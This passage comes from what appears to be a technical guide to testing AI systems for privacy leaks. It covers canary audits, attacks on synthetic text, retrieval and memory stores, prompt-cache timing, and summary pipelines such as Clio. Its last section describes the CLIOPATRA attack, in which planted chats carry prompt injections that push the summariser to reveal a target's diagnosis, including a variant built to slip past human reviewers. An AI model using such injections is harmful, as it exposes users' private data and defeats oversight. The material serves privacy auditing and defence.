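| Change to the audit | 95% lower bound before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Starting each canary with ordinary text instead of random tokens | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Including each canary in 1% of updates instead of 10% | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Training for 10 updates instead of 1,000 | 0.84 | 0 |
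| Counting the loss on the whole canary instead of only the secret | 0.84 | 0 |

In the run with 10 updates, the model saw each canary about once, and the audit found no leakage. The theoretical guarantee was the same as before, so this result is better evidence that the test was weak than that the model was private.

The theoretical ε may also be higher than necessary, because it has to cover the worst possible record and an attacker who sees the whole training process. A model that releases only its final answers may leak less. However, a company cannot use the audit to claim that its true ε is 1, because a stronger attack could raise the lower bound. This audit also could not have exposed a false claim of ε = 4, because 100 guesses are too few to prove a value above 4.

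## Testing synthetic data, retrieval stores and shared caches

A company can keep its model private and still leak what a user said. It might release synthetic chats that the model wrote, let an assistant look up the user's old conversations, or answer a stranger faster because a shared cache holds the same text the user recently sent. Outsiders cannot test for these leaks with attacks that need the model's probabilities, but the provider can test for them by planting invented records, removing them and comparing the results.

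### Synthetic text

Suppose the epilepsy support service fine-tunes a model on its chats, uses it to generate synthetic chats, and gives those to a university. The university can't measure the model's loss on Marta's messages, but Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues showed in *The Canary's Echo* (2025) that synthetic text alone can reveal whether a record was in the training data.

They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on excerpts from film reviews and, separately, on news articles. Each fine-tuned model then wrote as many new texts as there were real ones. The researchers had prepared 1,000 canaries and planted about half of them, with 12 copies of each. A provider can run their most successful attack as follows:

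1. Count how often each word follows each other word in the synthetic text.
2. Use these counts to estimate the probability of each canary.
3. Fine-tune a few reference models with different canaries planted, have each one write its own synthetic dataset, and repeat the first two steps on those datasets.
4. Divide each canary's probability in the tested dataset by its average probability in the reference datasets. A high ratio points to membership.

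The estimate for a word b that follows a word a is

P(b | a) = (count of "a b" + 1) / (count of a + V)

where V is the number of different words in the synthetic text. Adding 1 stops a single unseen pair from reducing the whole canary's probability to zero.

Suppose a canary contains the words "tram depot". In the tested text, "tram" appears 40 times and "depot" follows it 9 times. If there are 10,000 different words and one is added to each count, the estimated probability that "depot" follows "tram" is 10/10,040, or about 0.1%. If "depot" follows "tram" only 4 times out of 40 in the reference text, the estimate for that text is about 0.05%. This pair alone doubles the canary's score, and a 50-word canary has 49 pairs of adjacent words.

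With real held-out texts as canaries, the attack reached an AUC of 0.74 for the reviews and 0.68 for the news articles. At a false positive rate of 1%, it found 10.4% of the planted reviews and 5.0% of the planted news articles. An attack on the models themselves found 14.8% of the reviews and 94.1% of the news articles. Keeping the model private therefore removed most of the risk for the news articles but much less for the reviews.

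A search for copied passages would have missed most of this leakage. Meeus and colleagues found that most four-word sequences from a typical canary never appeared in the synthetic reviews, whether or not the model had trained on the canary. But a canary's median word pair appeared 4.5 times on average if the model had trained on the canary and 3.5 times if it had not.

#### Canaries that leave traces in the output

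Strange canaries that work well in tests of a model often work poorly in tests of its synthetic data. A model may memorise a string of nonsense, but it is unlikely to write anything similar when prompted for a film review. Meeus and colleagues measured strangeness as perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each token. As perplexity rose to high levels, canaries became easier to detect from the model but harder to detect from its synthetic text, until the attack on the text did little better than chance.

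The researchers therefore designed canaries that start with ordinary text and end strangely. The model may produce something like the ordinary opening when it writes a normal review, and the strange ending makes the canary easier to memorise. They varied the length of the opening while keeping the overall perplexity about the same:

| Ordinary words at the start | Reviews: AUC | Reviews: found at 1% false positives | News: AUC | News: found at 1% false positives |
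|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.673 | 8.1% | 0.692 | 8.9% |
| 10 | 0.715 | 5.7% | 0.646 | 5.3% |
| 20 | 0.725 | 6.9% | 0.716 | 6.9% |
| 30 | 0.760 | 6.9% | 0.710 | 5.5% |
| All | 0.741 | 10.1% | 0.676 | 3.9% |

The mixed canaries gave the highest AUC on both datasets, but they did not find the most members at a false positive rate of 1%. With about 500 unplanted canaries, that rate allows only five false alarms, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The new design looks like a modest improvement.

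In these experiments, even a good canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often to be as easy to detect from synthetic text as from the model. A provider that plants only one copy of each canary may therefore detect none of them in the text.

To build the reference models, the attacker also needs the rest of the private dataset, the training settings and the prompts used to generate the text. A provider has all of these but the university would not, so the test is closer to a worst case than to an estimate of what the university could do.

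Planting canaries did little damage to the synthetic text. A classifier trained on synthetic reviews labeled 91.5% of real reviews correctly when the data had no canaries, and between 89.3% and 91.6% when the data had about 6,000 canary copies.

#### Training a second model on the synthetic text

In June 2026, Mitchell and colleagues published a stronger test that replaces the word counts with a language model. They planted canaries in the Enron e-mails, fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on them, and used it to generate 100,000 synthetic e-mails. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original Gemma on the synthetic e-mails and ran a membership test on it. A canary's score is the increase in its log-probability from the original Gemma to this second model.

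The method can detect changes too subtle to show up in word pairs. A canary may make a topic or turn of phrase slightly more common across thousands of e-mails, and training on all of them combines these small effects.

With ten copies of each canary, the two methods found these shares of the planted canaries at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Type of canary | Word-pair counts | Second model |
|---|---|---|
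| Written by a model at temperature 2.0 | 1.5% | 32.7% |
| Written by a model at temperature 0.8 | 1.2% | 17.2% |
| Real opening, strange ending | 1.8% | 17.2% |
| Real e-mails | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Random tokens | 1.3% | 2.4% |

The comparison understates what word-pair counts can do, because Mitchell and colleagues used them without reference models. They expect that reference models would improve both methods.

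The results also qualify the earlier advice about strange canaries. Random tokens still did badly, but fairly strange e-mails did better than real ones. Possible reasons are the more sensitive test and the much larger LoRA that Mitchell and colleagues used, which can memorise stranger text.

Detection depended heavily on the number of copies. With three copies instead of ten, the second model found at most 2.8% of any type of canary, not far above the 1% expected from guessing. A message that appears only once would probably be even harder to detect, although Marta's ten chats about the same problem might not be.

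The second model also leaked some of the canaries' text. When prompted with the start of a canary, it reproduced the continuation, exactly or nearly, more often for planted canaries than for held-out ones. A company therefore can't assume that text is safe to release just because a model wrote it.

The second model must train only on the synthetic text for the test to be valid. The paper's pseudocode also passes it the planted canaries, but this appears to be a mistake, since the description of the experiment mentions only the synthetic e-mails. Including the canaries would let the test find them even if the synthetic text revealed nothing.

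This method has the advantage of testing the exact dataset the company plans to release, but training the second model took as much computing power as the original fine-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues also tried only one dataset size, so they cannot say how much safer it would be to release 10,000 e-mails instead of 100,000.

### Retrieval stores

Suppose the support service also keeps hospital letters in a store that its assistant can search. An auditor can test whether a particular letter is in the store by asking the assistant questions that are hard to answer without that letter.

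Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, did this with 30 yes/no questions per document. A language model wrote the questions and a one-sentence description of the document. They put the description before every question to help the system find the document. Another model, which had the document in its input, supplied the correct answers. The score is

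S = (correct answers − λ × "I don't know" answers) / 30

The penalty λ applies to "I don't know" answers because they are stronger evidence that the document is missing than wrong answers are. With λ = 1, a system that gets 27 answers right and says "I don't know" once scores 0.87, while one that gets 14 right and says "I don't know" 12 times scores 0.07.

The researchers tested 1,000 stored and 1,000 unstored documents from each of three scientific and medical collections, using four language models. The AUC ranged from 0.93 to 0.995. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attacks identified between 51% (Llama 3.1) and 90% (Phi-4) of the stored documents in one medical collection. The lowest rate for any collection was 26%. These attacks are far more successful than most attacks on training data, probably because the model has the document's full text in its prompt when it answers. Testing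 a document cost less than two cents.

#### Controls for a retrieval test

A correct answer does not prove that the document was in the store. Llama 3.1 correctly answered 23 of the 30 questions about one document that was missing from the store, without retrieving anything. Testers should therefore also ask the questions with retrieval turned off.

A stored document may contain the same information as one that was held out, so Naseh and colleagues removed near-duplicates of the held-out documents. They also checked how often the search found the right document, because testers might otherwise mistake a poor search for good privacy protection. In the main experiments, the search found the right document for 93% to 99% of the questions, depending on the collection.

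The most useful control is to ask the same questions with and without the document in the store, as in *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (2026). The model's general knowledge and any similar documents stay the same, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from the document. A company can run this comparison on a retrieval store by deleting an invented letter from a test copy and repeating the questions, while for training data it has to train another model.

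### Assistant memory

A memory note such as "Marta drives a bus and has epilepsy" contains too little information for 30 different questions, and the assistant may be able to guess its contents from other notes. *MRMMIA* (Chen, Pang and Wang, 2026) therefore asks five questions about each note and follows each with another, such as "How do you know that?"

The follow-up helps distinguish a stored fact from a guess. In one example, the notes recorded that a user had a credit card app and that the app sent out special offers. When the researchers asked what the user did with the app, the assistant answered as if the user followed those offers, which was not in the notes. When they asked what information supported this, it replied that the user "likely" received offers through the app. A correct answer gets at most a third of the points if the assistant appears to have inferred it.

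Chen and colleagues tested two memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT, with notes from three collections of conversations. They used only the assistant's replies and found these shares of the stored notes at a false positive rate of 1%:

| Collection | Mem0 | MemGPT |
|---|---|---|
| PerLTQA | 72.1% | 77.0% |
| LoCoMo | 45.2% | 56.7% |
| MSC | 83.8% | 91.4% |

Without the follow-up questions, the share found on Mem0 fell to zero, but the answers may still have revealed something. Chen and colleagues also adapted Naseh and colleagues' yes/no test, which found no PerLTQA notes at this threshold despite an AUC of 0.97. This was probably because the scores took only a few values and more than 1% of the non-members tied for the highest one, so any cutoff that flagged a member would also have flagged those non-members. A finer scoring scale can avoid this problem.

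In every collection, the stored and held-out notes came from the same users, so the test could not succeed only by recognising a person's interests. The MSC results may still be too high, because the held-out notes came from a later conversation than the stored ones, and that conversation may have introduced new topics that the assistant could not guess from its memory. For the other two collections, the researchers split whole conversations at random, which makes this problem less likely.

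When Chen and colleagues told the assistant not to reveal, confirm or deny any stored detail, the share of details found on Mem0 fell only from 72.1% to 68.9%.

These results assume that the attacker can talk to an assistant that has the target's notes. Marta's employer could normally do so only if he had access to her account or the service kept all users' notes in one store. Providers should therefore start with a simpler test, saving an invented fact in one account and asking about it from another. A few hundred attempts could miss a rare leak, so the test is worth automating and running many more times.

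### Prompt caches

If customers share a cache, a fast reply can reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. A provider can test for this with two accounts in different organisations, following the method of Gu and colleagues:

1. From the first account, send a long prompt made of random letters.
2. From the second account, send a prompt with the same beginning and time how long the first token of the reply takes.
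3. From the second account, also send new random prompts of the same length and time those.
4. Collect many timings of both kinds in random order and compare them.

The null hypothesis is that nothing the first account sends affects the second account's response times, so both sets of timings come from the same distribution. Gu and colleagues tested this with a one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the two groups in the share of replies that arrive within a given time. For example, if 70% of the possible cache hits arrive within 0.4 seconds but only 30% of the other replies do, the gap at 0.4 seconds is 40 percentage points.

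With 250 timings in each group, the gap must be at least about 27 points to meet the researchers' threshold of one false alarm in a hundred million tests. That threshold is sensible for outsiders who plan to accuse a company of leaking data, but it can cause a real problem to be missed. Suppose a provider has ten servers with separate caches and sends each request to one at random. The second account reaches the server that holds the first account's prompt only one time in ten, so the true gap cannot exceed 10 points. Gu and colleagues dealt with this by sending the first prompt up to 25 times, which would fill more of the caches. A provider could also collect 2,500 timings in each group, which would lower the required gap to about 9 points.

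The researchers detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven shared caches among all customers: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected a model that converts text into numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI shared GPT-4o mini's caches only within an organisation, and Anthropic did the same for Claude 3 Haiku, as the companies' documentation stated.

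Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days to respond before publishing. The changes that followed included ending cache sharing between organisations and updating documentation. OpenAI fixed the affected model before the paper came out.

The attack worked best on prompts of about 1,000 tokens or more and did no better than chance on very short ones. Marta's employer would need to know exactly how her prompt began. Gu and colleagues could not recover an unknown prompt one token at a time, because a single extra matching token changed the response time too little to measure reliably. Repeating the measurement did not solve this, since the attacker's own guess may enter the cache and make the next reply faster. They warn that standard forms may be easier to attack, because the attacker already knows most of the text and has to guess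 only the personal details.

A provider should also check its own records of cache hits. The timing test did not detect DeepSeek's cache, but DeepSeek's replies include the number of tokens that came from it. The researchers used those counts to confirm that each user had a separate cache. A provider can use its records to check whether accounts share a cache, but it still needs timing tests to learn whether an outsider could notice.

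Giving each user a separate cache prevents this leak. Gu and colleagues expect this to preserve most of the speed benefit, because different users rarely send long prompts with the same opening. A provider could instead delay replies that use the cache until they take as long as the others. The provider would still save computing power, but customers would no longer get faster replies.

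## Testing published summaries of user conversations

Published summaries give an attacker less to work with than a model or a cache does. The attacker sees only a short text and a count for each cluster, and cannot send queries or time the replies. But a company cannot take its summaries back once they are public, and anyone can search them for signs of Marta. What they reveal depends on the software that writes them, so testers need to know what each stage of that software removes.

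### How Clio writes a summary

Anthropic's Clio, called Anthropic Insights since August 2026, has the best-documented design. Tamkin and colleagues describe the 2024 version, which works as follows:

1. A small Claude model reads each conversation and answers a fixed question about it, such as what the user wants, in at most two sentences. Anthropic instructs it to leave out personal details and all proper nouns. Marta's chat might become "advise a bus driver on whether to tell an employer about an epilepsy diagnosis".
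2. An embedding model turns this description into a list of 768 numbers. Descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, so they are close together when treated as points in space.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the points into k clusters. It starts with k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.
4. Clio drops every cluster that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
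5. A larger Claude model reads 50 random descriptions from the cluster and 50 from just outside it. It then writes the cluster summary, which consists of two sentences and a name of up to ten words.
6. The automated privacy checker, also a Claude model, grades the name and summary. Clio discards the cluster if the grade is below 3.

Clio then groups similar clusters under broader headings, working only from their names and summaries.

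The account minimum protects Marta by stopping her ten chats from forming a publishable cluster on their own. The first stage protects her less. It should remove her name and the hospital's, but it may leave "bus driver" and "epilepsy" because they are not proper nouns.

The summary stage has two conflicting aims. Anthropic wants the model to omit private information, but also to be specific enough to distinguish the cluster from its neighbours, which unusual details help to do. After the Imperial College team recognised an open-source project from a cluster's wording, Anthropic said it would substantially raise the minimum number of users and change how Claude writes the descriptions so that they carry over less of the conversations' distinctive phrasing.

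Anthropic also uses Clio to look for misuse, with the minimum sizes and the checker turned off. A small number of authorised staff can trace those results back to accounts. Tests of the published summaries do not cover this internal use.

### Anthropic's 2024 evaluation

Tamkin and colleagues measured how much private information remained at three points in the pipeline, using a sample of 5,000 Claude conversations. They used the checker's scale, on which a text scores 1 if it contains direct identifiers, 2 if it could identify a specific organisation or community, 3 if it could narrow the search to a few thousand people, 4 if it could identify someone only with a lot of extra context, and 5 if it contains only general details.

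About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% after the first stage. Almost all the finished cluster summaries scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

The first stage therefore removed most of the private information, but 1.5% of the descriptions still contained some. If those descriptions were spread evenly, more than half of random samples of 50 would include at least one. The model that writes the cluster summaries would often receive private details, and users' privacy would depend on it leaving them out.

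The evaluation suggests that it usually does, but the summaries were scored by the same prompted model that Clio uses as its last filter. If this checker fails to recognise some kind of leak, it lets the summary through and also scores it as safe. Anthropic tested the checker separately on labelled examples, but an independent judge would have been better for measuring the whole pipeline.

The last result also rests on fewer cases than the first two, because it counts clusters instead of conversations. Anthropic has not published k, since spammers could use it to work out how much they can send before Clio groups their messages. Its cost estimate assumes 100 conversations per cluster, which would make 50 clusters from 5,000 conversations. By the rule of three, finding no bad summary among 50 is consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%. One table in the paper lists a sample of 25,000 for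 this test, which would make 250 clusters and lower the limit to about 1.2%.

The scale measures how identifiable a person is, regardless of how sensitive the information is. Anthropic's instructions to the checker give a conversation about a user's severe suicidal thoughts as an example of a 5, because nothing in the description points to a particular person. A summary about bus drivers with epilepsy might also score 4 or 5. That score would be fair for most readers, but a colleague who saw Marta collapse might recognize her from the summary.

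### Urania

Tamkin and colleagues argue that formal guarantees such as differential privacy are difficult to apply to rich text. Urania, built by Liu and colleagues at Google, gets around this by never showing any conversations to the model that writes the summaries. It works as follows:

1. Make a list of about 200 permitted keywords. They can come from public chats, or from the private ones if a noisy count shows that enough conversations share each word.
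2. Summarise and embed each conversation, much as Clio does.
3. Find the cluster centres with a version of k-means that adds random noise. Assign each conversation to its nearest centre, but never release these assignments.
4. Add noise to the size of each cluster and drop those that fall below a threshold.
5. Take a sample of conversations from each remaining cluster and have a model choose up to five permitted keywords for each. Count the choices, add noise to the counts, and keep the most common keywords.
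6. Have a model write the summary from those keywords alone.

This process can reveal the name of Marta's hospital only if the name is on the list. Her chat can add at most one to each of five keyword counts. If the keyword step has an ε of 1, the noise typically shifts each count by about five, which hides her contribution. The final step adds no privacy loss because it uses only results that already contain noise.

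The proof doesn't seem to account for the fact that Urania samples a fixed number of conversations from a large cluster. If Marta's chat enters the sample, someone else's drops out, so up to ten keyword choices can change instead of five. In the worst case, the ε for this step could be twice the stated value. Sampling each conversation independently would avoid the problem.

#### The loss of detail

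Liu and colleagues ran Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats, and compared its summaries with those of a simplified pipeline modelled on Clio. They measured the share of topics in the simplified pipeline's summaries that also appeared in Urania's. The total ε below is the sum of the values for the separate steps, including the choice of keywords:

| Total ε | Share of topics kept |
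|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to about 300 at the strongest. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the noisy version of k-means, which finds fewer usable centres as the noise increases and places some centres so far from the data that no conversation is assigned to them.

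Even the strongest setting, ε = 5, gives a fairly loose guarantee. An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a conversation is in the data could in theory become 99.3% sure.

Some summaries are wrong as well as vague. One user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The simplified pipeline put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A researcher studying which languages people use would learn nothing from the second label.

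A language model asked to compare the two sets of summaries preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time, but both sets scored poorly when a model rated them separately, averaging below 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model favours broad labels and that people would notice the missing detail.

#### The membership test

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the summaries reveal that a sensitive conversation was in the data. They wrote 100 synthetic conversations, one of them a sensitive chat about health. They ran each pipeline 200 times and included the sensitive chat in half of the runs. They scored each run by the embedding similarity between the sensitive chat and the closest summary.

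The AUC, here the chance that a run with the sensitive chat scores higher than a run without it, was 0.58 for the simplified pipeline and 0.53 for Urania. Guessing would give 0.5.

This is weak evidence that Urania leaks less. With 100 runs of each kind, chance alone typically moves an AUC by about 0.04, so the gap between 0.58 and 0.53 could easily be luck. Detecting a gap that small reliably would take about ten times as many runs. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that Clio costs about $0.0005 per conversation, so 2,000 runs on 100 conversations would cost about $100.

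The guarantee does not explain Urania's low score either. The test used ε = 21, which allows an output to be more than a billion times as likely with the sensitive chat as without it. Either the design hides the chat in some other way, or the attack was too weak to find it.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they generated the conversations casually and that a more sophisticated test might do better against either pipeline. Annamalai and colleagues later built a much stronger attack on Clio by planting conversations. The 0.58 comes from a simplified pipeline rather than Clio itself, and that pipeline has no minimum cluster size, no automated privacy checker and no instruction to leave out personal details.

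### CanaryBench

A canary test gives a more direct answer because testers know which strings to look for. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, January 2026) uses 3,000 synthetic conversations on 24 topics. Each conversation has a 60% chance of containing a canary, such as an invented e-mail address, phone number, street address or unusual phrase. The software uses k-means to group the conversations by the words they contain, then writes a summary of each group. A canary counts as leaked if it appears word for word in a summary.

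The main test used a summariser that quotes examples from the cluster. Summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained canaries (96%) leaked at least one, but only 51 of the 1,835 canaries in the data (2.8%) leaked. The rates differ because each cluster held about 35 canaries and its summary usually exposed just one. A company that reported only one of these rates would mislead readers, because almost every summary leaked something even though each individual's risk was fairly low.

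Mehta then added two defences at once, a minimum cluster size of 25 conversations and pattern-matching software that masks text such as e-mail addresses and phone numbers. No canaries leaked, and the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

Mehta did not test the defences separately, but the published counts show that masking mattered more than the size threshold. All 32 remaining clusters contained canaries, and only two of the original 52 had not leaked. If the clusters were the same in both runs, at least 30 of the 32 would still have leaked without masking. The size threshold removed 22 clusters but did little to stop the leaks, because a large cluster's summary can quote one person as easily as a small one's. The threshold also counts conversations, not users, so one very active user could fill a cluster.

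The masking result is too favourable as well, because Mehta designed the patterns to match strings that look like the canaries. Exact matching may also miss partial leaks. For example, if a summary quotes a planted street address and the software masks only the ZIP code, the test finds no leak because the full string no longer appears, but the summary still shows the street and house number.

CanaryBench uses none of Clio's components. Clio's models write new descriptions under instructions to omit private details, while Mehta's summariser deliberately copies text, so the 96% is not an estimate of Clio's leak rate. The result still gives companies a good reason not to show example messages next to their usage statistics. The test is simple enough to run after every software update.

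### SHIP

In October 2026, another team at Google proposed dropping cluster summaries. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the questions analysts want to answer. For example, a health service might want to know which jobs come up in chats about a new diagnosis and what advice the assistant gives. A language model turns these questions into attributes, such as occupation, diagnosis and type of advice.

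SHIP then builds a tree of categories for each attribute, up to three levels deep. Marta's diagnosis might go under illness, then neurological illness, then epilepsy. At each level, a model suggests a category for every conversation. SHIP adds noise to each category's count and keeps the category only if the noisy count passes a threshold. Another model receives the categories that passed and uses general knowledge to suggest others that might be missing. This helps with common illnesses that are rare in the data.

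Finally, SHIP produces a synthetic table in which each row describes an invented conversation by its categories. The table roughly preserves how often categories occur together, so an analyst can estimate how many bus drivers ask about epilepsy, even though no row describes Marta's conversation. As in Urania, the differential privacy guarantee covers one conversation.

To compare usefulness, Chen and colleagues gave a language model each system's output and asked it 300 factual questions about each dataset. These are the shares it answered correctly for WildChat and for a synthetic collection:

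| ε | Urania, WildChat | SHIP, WildChat | Urania, synthetic | SHIP, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 63.0% | 3.3% | 71.3% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 53.3% | 20.3% | 72.0% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 58.7% | 23.3% | 67.0% |

The comparison favours SHIP because Chen and colleagues built it to answer questions like these, while Urania is meant for open-ended exploration. The correct answers also came from three-level category trees like SHIP's own. Still, SHIP's lead over Urania is large, and SHIP also beat simpler systems that produce tables, the best of which answered about 46% of the WildChat questions correctly. SHIP's scores do not improve as ε rises, so privacy noise is probably not its main limitation.

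SHIP processed a random 2% of the WildChat conversations, and the stated ε values hold only if the attacker doesn't know which ones. Against an attacker who knew that Marta's chat was in the sample, an ε of 1 would become about 4.5.

SHIP also misses anything its categories do not cover. In one test, a user moved from programming to finance, chemistry, a lawsuit and history, but SHIP recorded only programming. Analysts who do not yet know what to ask may still need a system like Clio.

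SHIP leaves privacy testers less free text to check. Wording from a conversation could come through mainly in the category names, so testers should look for canaries there. The experiments measured only how useful the tables are. The privacy claim rests on a proof, so testers should still check that the software does what the proof assumes.

### A test for any summary pipeline

The following procedure applies to Clio, Urania, SHIP and similar systems:

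1. Fix the models, prompts and minimum sizes. List everything that readers will receive, including names, counts and category trees, and decide how small a group of candidates counts as a breach.
2. Invent several hundred users and write a few differently worded chats for each. Give each user some facts that an acquaintance would know, such as a job and a town, one hidden fact, such as a diagnosis, and a random string, such as a clinic reference.
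3. Flip a coin for each invented user to decide whether to add all of that user's chats to a background collection as large as in a real run. Spread the users across topics. Thirty invented tram drivers with epilepsy could form a cluster of their own, which would create a leak that no real user faces.
4. Run the pipeline many times with new coin flips, because the clusters and the wording of the summaries change from run to run.
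5. Save the output of every stage and record where each hidden fact disappears. Suppose 1,000 facts go in, 600 survive the first stage, 400 of those are in clusters large enough to publish, and five appear in cluster summaries. If the checker catches three of the five, the final leak rate is only 0.2%, but the checker has missed two of the five leaks it saw.
6. Search the published text for the random strings, and then for hidden facts in other words. An exact search for "epilepsy" would miss "a seizure disorder". Use people for this, or a model other than the one that serves as the checker.
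7. Give an attacker the published output and the known facts about each user, and let the attacker guess the hidden fact or make no guess. Do the same for the held-out users, and count only the success beyond theirs as a leak.
8. Turn off one protection at a time and repeat the test. This shows whether the minimum size, the instructions or the checker is doing the work, and what would happen if one of them failed.
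9. Repeat the attack with an attacker who can add conversations before the pipeline runs.
10. Report results per user as well as per summary. For a membership test, give the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, and if the system claims an ε, the audited lower bound. If nothing leaks, give the highest leak rate that the number of trials cannot rule out.

The company should repeat the test whenever it changes a model or a prompt. As Liu and colleagues point out, instructions that make one model leave out private details may not work on the next.

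## The planted-conversation attack on conversation summaries

A company that tests its summaries only against people who read them will miss an attacker who also writes some of the conversations. Annamalai and colleagues built such an attack, CLIOPATRA, the first published against a system like Clio. They ran their own copy of Clio, based on the design and prompts in the 2024 paper, and tried to learn the medical histories of invented patients. They did not use Anthropic's servers or any real user's data.

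### Why a minimum cluster size fails

Suppose Clio publishes a cluster only if it holds at least 50 conversations. Marta's conversation is in a cluster of 50, and strangers wrote the other 49. A reader of the summary cannot tell which details are hers, because any of the 50 people could have supplied them.

Now suppose the attacker wrote the other 49. The cluster still passes the size check, but the attacker knows what is in every conversation except Marta's. If the summary mentions a disease that the attacker never wrote about, that detail must have come from her.

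To get into this position, the attacker has to write chats that Clio will put in the same cluster as Marta's. Clio groups conversations by meaning, so the attacker may need only a rough idea of what Marta wrote about. Clio also requires a minimum number of accounts per cluster, so the attacker needs many accounts as well as many chats.

The minimum cluster size can even help the attacker. With 49 planted chats and a minimum of 50, Clio drops the planted cluster unless another conversation joins it. If the cluster appears in the published results, the attacker knows that at least one other conversation joined it.

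A summary of 49 similar chats and one slightly different one would normally describe the 49. The planted chats therefore also contain prompt injections, which are passages that a language model may mistake for instructions. These are meant to make Clio's models keep details they should leave out.

This weakness predates language models. In *Research highlight*, the privacy consultant Ted points out that researchers have known for decades that k-anonymity, the rule that every published group must contain at least k people, fails against attackers who can interfere with the data. *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!* (2023) gives an example from FLoC, a since-abandoned Google system that grouped web users with similar browsing histories. An attacker adds two fake users to make a group large enough to split, and one of the new groups contains only the fakes and one real person.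 The attacker made up the fakes' browsing histories, and the real person's history is similar, so the attacker now has a good idea of it.

According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI also relies on a minimum size, publishing usage results only if they cover at least 100 users, and an attacker could supply most of the 100. OpenAI's system sorts chats into fixed categories, so planted chats are unlikely to make it write out a diagnosis. An attacker might still learn which category the target's chat was in by subtracting the planted chats from a published count, though the researchers did not try this.

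### The experiment

Annamalai and colleagues attacked one invented patient at a time:

1. They drew 1,000 random conversations from WildChat.
2. They had a Claude model write a chat about the patient and added it. Each chat gave the patient's age, gender and symptoms, along with one of 47 diseases as medical history.
3. They added the planted chats, written by an attacker who knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom.
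4. They ran their copy of Clio with a minimum cluster size of 50.
5. The attacker read the cluster summaries and named the disease.

They did this for 100 patients and repeated the experiment with four families of models running the copy of Clio. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly guessed the disease for 22% of the patients from age, gender and symptom alone.

The attacker either searched the text of the summaries for the known facts and the name of a disease, or gave all the summaries to a language model. If the attacker found nothing useful, it guessed, except in another version of the text search, where it made no guess.

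| Models running the copy | Target joined the planted cluster | Correct, text search | Correct, language model | Abstention rate | Precision when guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 89% | 71% | 81% | 35% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 46% | 37% | 44% | 81% | 100% |
| Llama | 52% | 37% | 42% | 80% | 100% |
| Claude | 43% | 34% | 39% | 83% | 100% |

The last two columns, which describe the attacker who could abstain, show the leak more clearly than the overall success rates, which include lucky guesses. With the Claude models, the text search gave 34 correct answers. The attacker who could abstain named a disease for only 17 patients and was right about all of them. The other 17 correct answers came from guessing. For the 17 patients whose disease the summaries revealed, guessing alone would have given about four correct answers.

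Seventeen correct guesses out of 17 are too few to support the claim by Annamalai and colleagues that such an attacker can be "absolutely confident" in a guess. At 95% confidence, the true precision could be as low as 84%. A guess that is right 84% of the time is still alarming if it is about Marta, and much more useful to her employer than one that is right 22% of the time.

The 22% also depends on what the guessing model is given. When the researchers gave it an example of each disease, it was right for 36% of patients. The text search with the Claude models then reached 44%, so its lead over guessing shrank from 12 points to eight. A better guesser doesn't help the attacker who can abstain, which is another reason to prefer measuring that attacker's success.

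#### Why the models differed

Much of the difference between model families arises in Clio's first stage, where a small model describes the target's chat. The attacker cannot influence this description, yet with Claude, 49% of the descriptions contained the disease and 27% contained symptoms. With Qwen, the figures were 73% and 92%. Anthropic wrote the prompts for Claude, so the Qwen result is better evidence about what happens when a company copies the design than about Anthropic's own system.

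A smaller experiment shows how much depends on this first stage. It used 100 invented chats in which a user asks for help building an app and includes a random 24-character access key. The attacker knew the type of app and the company's name but could not have guessed the key. With the Claude models, the attacker recovered the key from 56 of the chats. In the other 44, the first-stage description had already left out the key, so every key that got past the first stage reached the attacker. However, the invented users had asked the assistant to reproduce the key exactly, which may have encouraged the first model to keep it.

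#### What the experiment left out

All the success rates above come from runs without the automated privacy checker. Annamalai and colleagues tested the checker separately, and it rejected none of the summaries that revealed a disease. The copy also had no human reviewers, whereas Anthropic's staff read every cluster in the 2026 pilot.

The researchers built a version of the attack to get past such reviewers. With the Claude models, it worked almost as often as the ordinary version. They judged it by whether the summaries still stated the patient's age, gender or symptoms, and about 15% did. This measure does not show whether someone whose job is to read clusters would have become suspicious.

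The invented chats were also convenient targets because the researchers required each one to state everything the attacker would need. Marta asked whether she had to tell her employer about her epilepsy, but she may never have described a symptom, which would make her chat harder to match. Some of the real WildChat messages that the researchers print for comparison ask the assistant for a diagnosis, so they contain no known disease for the attacker to extract.

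### Larger collections

Anthropic analyses far more than 1,000 conversations at a time, and the attack gets much weaker as the number grows. Annamalai and colleagues measured this with a new set of patients and an attacker who knew five symptoms instead of one. These are the results with the Claude models:

| Conversations analysed | Abstention rate | Patients exposed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 74% | 26 |
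| 10,000 | 92% | 8 |
| 100,000 | 98% | 2 |

The average cluster size was fixed at 50 conversations, so a larger collection had more clusters, and the target's chat was more likely to end up in a cluster without the planted chats.

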